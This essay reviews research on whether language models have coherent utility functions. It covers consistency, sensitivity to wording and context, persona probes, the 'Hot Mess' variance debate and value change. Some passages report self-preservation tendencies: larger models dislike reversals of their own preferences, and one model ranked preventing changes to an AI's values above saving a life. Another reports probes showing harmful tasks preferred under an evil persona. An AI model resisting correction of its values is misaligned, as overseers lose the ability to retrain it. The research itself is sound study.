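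Suppose a pet parrot has an average utility of 0 and the same variance. If the model chooses the horse over the parrot 84 per cent of the time, it should choose the kayak over the parrot 98 per cent of the time. That prediction could be false, so a good fit is informative. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, which the fit has to explain with only 1,000 numbers. Researchers test the fit on pairs they left out of the fitting. Its score is the share of those pairs in which the model more often chose the outcome with the higher average utility. The score ignores how much more often, so a prediction of 84 per cent counts as correct even if the true figure is 55 per cent. Since the researchers fix the list of outcomes in advance, they can't improve a bad fit by redescribing the outcomes, which is the method behind the trivial utility function in the first section.

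The utilities fitted to a model's answers get their units from how inconsistent those answers are, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities come from preferences between gambles. A model could fit the formula perfectly and still refuse gambles with higher expected utility than the alternatives, so whether it maximises expected utility needs a separate test.

### What forced choices hide

A question that allows only "A" or "B" can't reveal a preference gap. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) points out that people's clear and torn judgements look the same in a forced comparison.

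Mazeika and colleagues gave an example from GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024. When asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. In both orders, it chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. The researchers concluded that answering "A" both times expressed indifference, and they found that counting such answers as an even split made the utilities fit much better. But the small-improvement test, which the nurse's extra £100 illustrated, needs a smaller step than $3,000 to $10,000. If GPT-4o preferred $4,000 to $3,000 but still answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $4,000 and the car, its preferences would have a gap.

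The random-utility model could hide that gap. Suppose it gives $3,000 a mean utility of 0 and $4,000 a mean of 2, both with almost no variance, and gives the car a mean of 1 with a variance of 100. It then predicts that $4,000 nearly always beats $3,000, while the car beats $3,000 in 54 per cent of choices and $4,000 in 46 per cent. The trained model's inability to compare cars with money would look like a noisy utility for cars.

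*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) avoids repeated questioning by reading the probability of each answer directly from the network. This makes it possible to check, for instance, whether preferences are transitive or whether an option is equally likely under two different labels. But a network gives every possible answer some probability, so this method doesn't reveal gaps either.

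Models may not use a "can't decide" option even when it is the correct answer. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could work out what someone else would choose, given that person's preferences. When the preferences left two bundles of goods incomparable, two models almost never answered "can't decide", although they were always right when the preferences did determine an answer.

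A single utility function can also hide a mixture of several. On the board described earlier, Alice, Bob and Carol each ranked X, Y and Z differently. A model that followed one of their rankings at random each time would choose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, each two thirds of the time. No random-utility model of the kind above can produce that pattern, because X would need a higher average utility than Y, Y than Z, and Z than X. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) looks for such mixtures in models whose parameters are public, using questions about which of two jokes is funnier, which of two cities is larger, or whom to sacrifice in a moral dilemma. It reports that several orderings predict the answers better than one. This counts against full consistency even within one setting. It doesn't show that a model contains competing parts, since a model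 might also switch between readings of the question.

### Consistency rises with capability

Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models released in 2023 and 2024, and compared the results with each model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The largest models had circular preferences in less than 1 per cent of sets of three outcomes, compared with the 25 per cent expected if a model chose at random between each pair. Larger models were also more decisive, and fitted utilities predicted their choices better.

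To test for expected utility, the researchers added lotteries to the list of outcomes, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. They fitted a utility to each lottery from the model's choices and compared it with the average utility of the prizes, weighted by their probabilities. The difference was smaller in more capable models. Those models might just have been doing the arithmetic in the question, so the researchers also tried uncertain events with no stated probabilities. For example, the utility of a Democratic victory in 2028 should equal the average utility of victories by the possible Democratic candidates, weighted by their chances. The difference was again smaller in more capable models.

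These results all concern consistency at one moment. The same paper reports that GPT-4o's choices between money now and money later closely follow the curve that Ainslie used for pigeons and people, and that this curve fits larger models better than smaller ones. The nurse's plan reversed on Saturday evening because the nurse's preferences followed the same curve. So evidence that a model has one utility function when it is asked is compatible with evidence that its choices would change from one day to the next.

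*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), a more recent replication, tested 20 models ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models had to carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, a model chose which of two questions to answer, with most of the questions taken from the website Quora. Circular preferences became rarer as capability rose, with a correlation of −0.67.

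The trend was less certain in another experiment, on professional tasks. When Wang and colleagues excluded models that strongly favoured the first or second position, the correlation for these tasks was only −0.25, which could easily be chance. For the Quora questions it was still −0.60, although a second statistic based on ranks was no longer significant. Wang and colleagues prefer the results with every model included, because they regard circular preferences as incoherent whatever their cause. This conflicts with Mazeika and colleagues' view that a model which always answers "A" is indifferent between the options. If Mazeika and colleagues are right, some of the apparent gain in consistency is a fall in indifference.

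### Wording, order and format

Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options and rephrased the request. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini hardly changed. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found far less stability when they gave GPT-4o and four other leading models of the time 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Listing the answers in reverse order, or asking the model to answer with a number instead of words, often shifted its answers by more than the typical difference between countries' answers.

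Khan and colleagues also had models judge pairs of job applications that differed in cultural tone. The ratings changed if a model had to give reasons first, if it rated each application separately, or if the question called the model a careers adviser rather than a hiring manager. The two results are less contradictory than they look, because Mazeika and colleagues always used a forced choice between two outcomes, while Khan and colleagues changed the type of answer as well as the wording.

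The choice of answer options matters most for the best-known claim in *Utility Engineering*, that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4o compare lives in 11 countries, using one scale with a neutral midpoint and one without. GPT-4o favoured some countries over others on the scale without a midpoint, but answered "No preference" for every pair when the midpoint was available.

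Mazeika and colleagues had noted that the model might deny such a preference if asked outright. The two groups therefore disagree mainly about which answers to believe. The forced answers carry some information, because both groups found unequal valuations despite using different scales. But they are weak evidence about what the model would do when it can treat people equally. A neutral answer is also ambiguous, because it could mean that the model values the lives equally or that it declines to compare them.

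Wording can greatly change a model's answer even when the model has only two fixed answers to choose from. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and o3-mini on two well-known moral dilemmas about killing one person to save several, using four different wordings. Some answers shifted by 69 to 100 percentage points, and the author concludes that no wording is a better guide than the others to what a model really thinks.

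### The same outcomes in a different task

Rewording a question barely changes its setting, so Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, varied the setting itself. They asked models to choose between outcomes in five contexts: a bare question, and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. They then fitted separate utilities for each context, using 50 outcomes and the same kind of random-utility model.

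The broad order of the outcomes was almost the same in every context, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. Saving a life ranked above receiving money, which ranked above debt. But 61 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts, and the exchange rates changed more. The last column of the table below compares the largest and smallest of the five exchange rates for a typical pair of outcomes.

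| Model | Outcomes that changed rank | Average change in rank | Largest exchange rate ÷ smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 2.7 places | 1.69 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60% | 1.5 places | 2.15 |
| Qwen3 30B | 70% | 3.0 places | 2.33 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 2.9 places | 2.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 2.6 places | 3.68 |

When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing a change to an AI's own values above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for none of the regions when it was writing a news article.

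Comparing the largest and smallest of the five exchange rates exaggerates the usual difference, which was a factor of 1.55 for a typical pair of contexts. An exchange rate can also become very large if the utility it divides by is close to zero. But changing the task clearly matters more than changing the wording. In a parallel test on Llama 3.3 70B, with questions about countries, changing the task had a significant effect in 37 per cent of comparisons, and rewording did in 10 per cent.

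Trhlik and colleagues call Claude Sonnet 4.6 the model most sensitive to context and Llama 3.1 8B the least. Their table supports this for exchange rates. But the two models changed the ranks of outcomes by about the same amount, and more of Llama's changes may have failed to reach significance because its answers were noisier. Five models are too few to establish that more capable models respond more to context, but if they do, they would resemble the cleaning robot. A model writing a Reddit post may be predicting what a Reddit user would say, and the experiment can't separate that from a change in the model's own utilities.

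Other choices vary with the setting too. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) compares 30 models on choices between short-term and long-term benefits across eight scenarios. In some models the share of long-term choices varied by more than 20 percentage points between scenarios, while in others it barely changed.

Where a model's choices do stay the same, it may be because the model uses the same method of calculation each time. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) reports that newer models choose between risky options more consistently than older ones. They come closest to maximising expected value when they can see both options together or reason before answering, conditions that let them calculate it. The paper tentatively suggests that a model is stable when the scenario lets it settle on a single rule, whatever that rule is. Such a model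 would look like an expected utility maximiser without having any fixed attitude to risk.

### Conversations, characters and the inside of the network

A long conversation can also change what a model appears to value. Mazeika and colleagues found that utilities stayed nearly constant when they placed their questions after long records of software work, but those records had nothing to do with values. *Model vs. User* (2026) follows conversations with a user who leans towards some value. Models began by expressing their own leaning strongly, then moved towards a milder position closer to the user's. The effect doesn't always last. In one condition, four methods of steering a model towards valuing power all worked for three or four turns, but under one of them the model had moved back by the seventh turn towards its default concern for everyone's welfare.

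Drift may also level off. *Drift No More?* (2025) finds that models move away from a user's original instructions only up to a point, and that a reminder brings them part of the way back. The study measured how well models follow instructions, so it doesn't show that drift in a model's own values levels off too.

Researchers can also train a probe, a simple formula that estimates some quantity from a network's internal activity. Mazeika and colleagues trained probes that predicted an outcome's fitted utility more accurately in larger models. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues trained a probe to predict which tasks Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B would choose. It normally scored harmful tasks lower than harmless ones, but the order reversed when the model played an evil character.

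A network may therefore have a stable way of representing how good an option is, while the value it gives each option depends on which character it is playing. This is evidence against the network having the same utilities in every setting, at least when a prompt can change the character. It doesn't settle whether the network contains competing drives, as shard theory predicts, because a probe that reads one number can't show whether one drive or several produced it.

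### From preferences to actions

Most of these results come from asking models what they prefer, and people's stated preferences often differ from what they do. Wang and colleagues therefore had models carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same job. They chose the shorter version more often for tedious work, such as converting numbers to Roman numerals, than for creative work, such as inventing metaphors. The difference was larger in more capable models.

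In the Quora experiment, almost every model preferred questions that led to the kind of text it wrote when told to write whatever it liked. Wang and colleagues doubt that developers trained for either preference, since customers want tedious work done. Their method assumes that having to do a task gives a model a reason to choose honestly. This assumption is plausible for a person who will be bored by the task, but less obvious for a model.

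If a utility function guides a model's behaviour, the model should also work harder for outcomes it ranks highly. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) fitted utilities to models' choices, then tested whether offering preferred outcomes as rewards improved performance. It found no reliable effect, according to Wang and colleagues. The models may have disbelieved the offer or had no extra effort to give, but the result is still some evidence against the view that a fitted utility function drives the model's behaviour.

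Measured preferences predict a model's behaviour better when the behaviour is itself a choice. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60 per cent of the time. Slama and colleagues, whom Zhou and Ackerman cite, found that preferences predicted a model's advice on donations and which requests it refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well it did its tasks. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that the measured gap between what models say and what they choose depends on how researchers ask the questions. So models may choose consistently in surveys and in their work without the same utilities governing both.

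### Bias and variance in long tasks

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied models' errors on longer problems. They gave models the same problem at least 30 times and split the error into squared bias plus variance. Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one, and variance measures how much the attempts differ from their average. They call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence". The higher this share, the more the model fails in different ways each time rather than repeating the same mistake.

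The tasks included hard science questions, general knowledge questions, questions about AI safety and repairing faulty software. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. Variance made up a larger share of the error on problems where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. It also made up a larger share in longer attempts than in shorter attempts at the same problem, although both succeeded about equally often.

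Longer reasoning may be a symptom of failure rather than a cause, because an attempt that is going wrong tends to run longer. When Hägele and colleagues told the models to reason for longer, variance's share of the error fell slightly in every model except Claude Sonnet 4.

In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the share of error due to variance stayed the same or rose as model size increased, though this trend was noisy. A more capable model may therefore still behave differently each time it attempts a hard task.

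This is compatible with the finding that capable models have more coherent preferences, because the two studies measure different things. Utilities are fitted to repeated answers, and the noise in those answers is modelled as variance. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers similarly reduces variance. A model can therefore have a stable ranking of outcomes and still be erratic in a long task, where it can't average over many attempts.

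Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper predicts that the failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will probably not fit the pursuit of any stable goal. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the paper's measure of incoherence, the share of a model's error due to variance, has little to do with goals. By this measure, a model with tiny errors, nearly all of them due to variance, is highly incoherent, while a rock, which never varies, is perfectly coherent.

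Software with one test illustrates the problem. Hägele and colleagues score each test as 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, then measure the squared distance of the score from 1.

| Attempts that pass | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Variance's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 10% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

Variance's share of the error always equals the pass rate, so a model that gets better at the task becomes more "incoherent". This doesn't obviously explain the result about longer attempts, since those succeeded about as often as shorter ones. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the paper's results also fit an explanation unrelated to the models.

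A system can have a goal and still show variance in its behaviour. A traveller trying to reach Cardiff who has to guess at every junction will end up somewhere different each time. Something similar seems to happen in one of the paper's experiments, where Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers took this to suggest that the networks learned the objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

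The tests could also miss a harmful goal unrelated to the questions, because a system with such a goal might answer them all correctly. According to the paper itself, bias could come to dominate as systems improve if developers train for the wrong objective. In the discussion of the first critique, a participant, apparently one of the paper's authors, agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for AI safety. These objections weaken the prediction about goals more than the finding about unreliable performance.

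### Changing a model's values

Mazeika and colleagues tested models' attitudes to changes in their own preferences by adding outcomes in which a model's preference between two things would later reverse. Larger models showed more aversion to reversals of their strong preferences. The researchers note that this doesn't show any model actively resisting a change.

Researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 10,000 questions to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly. The training reduced political bias and carried over to new scenarios. Utilities fitted to a model's choices can evidently be quite easy to change, although this was a small model, and the preference against having their values changed was strongest in large models.

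*Value Drifts* (2025) follows models through two stages of training, in which they first imitate example conversations and then learn from comparisons between better and worse answers. The first stage largely fixed the values that the models expressed, and the second changed them very little. Two sets of example conversations produced different values, although people use both mainly to teach models to follow instructions. The comparisons may have given the models little reason to change, so the small changes in the second stage don't necessarily indicate resistance. Unlike Turner's robot, the models in these two training experiments had no chance to protect their values.
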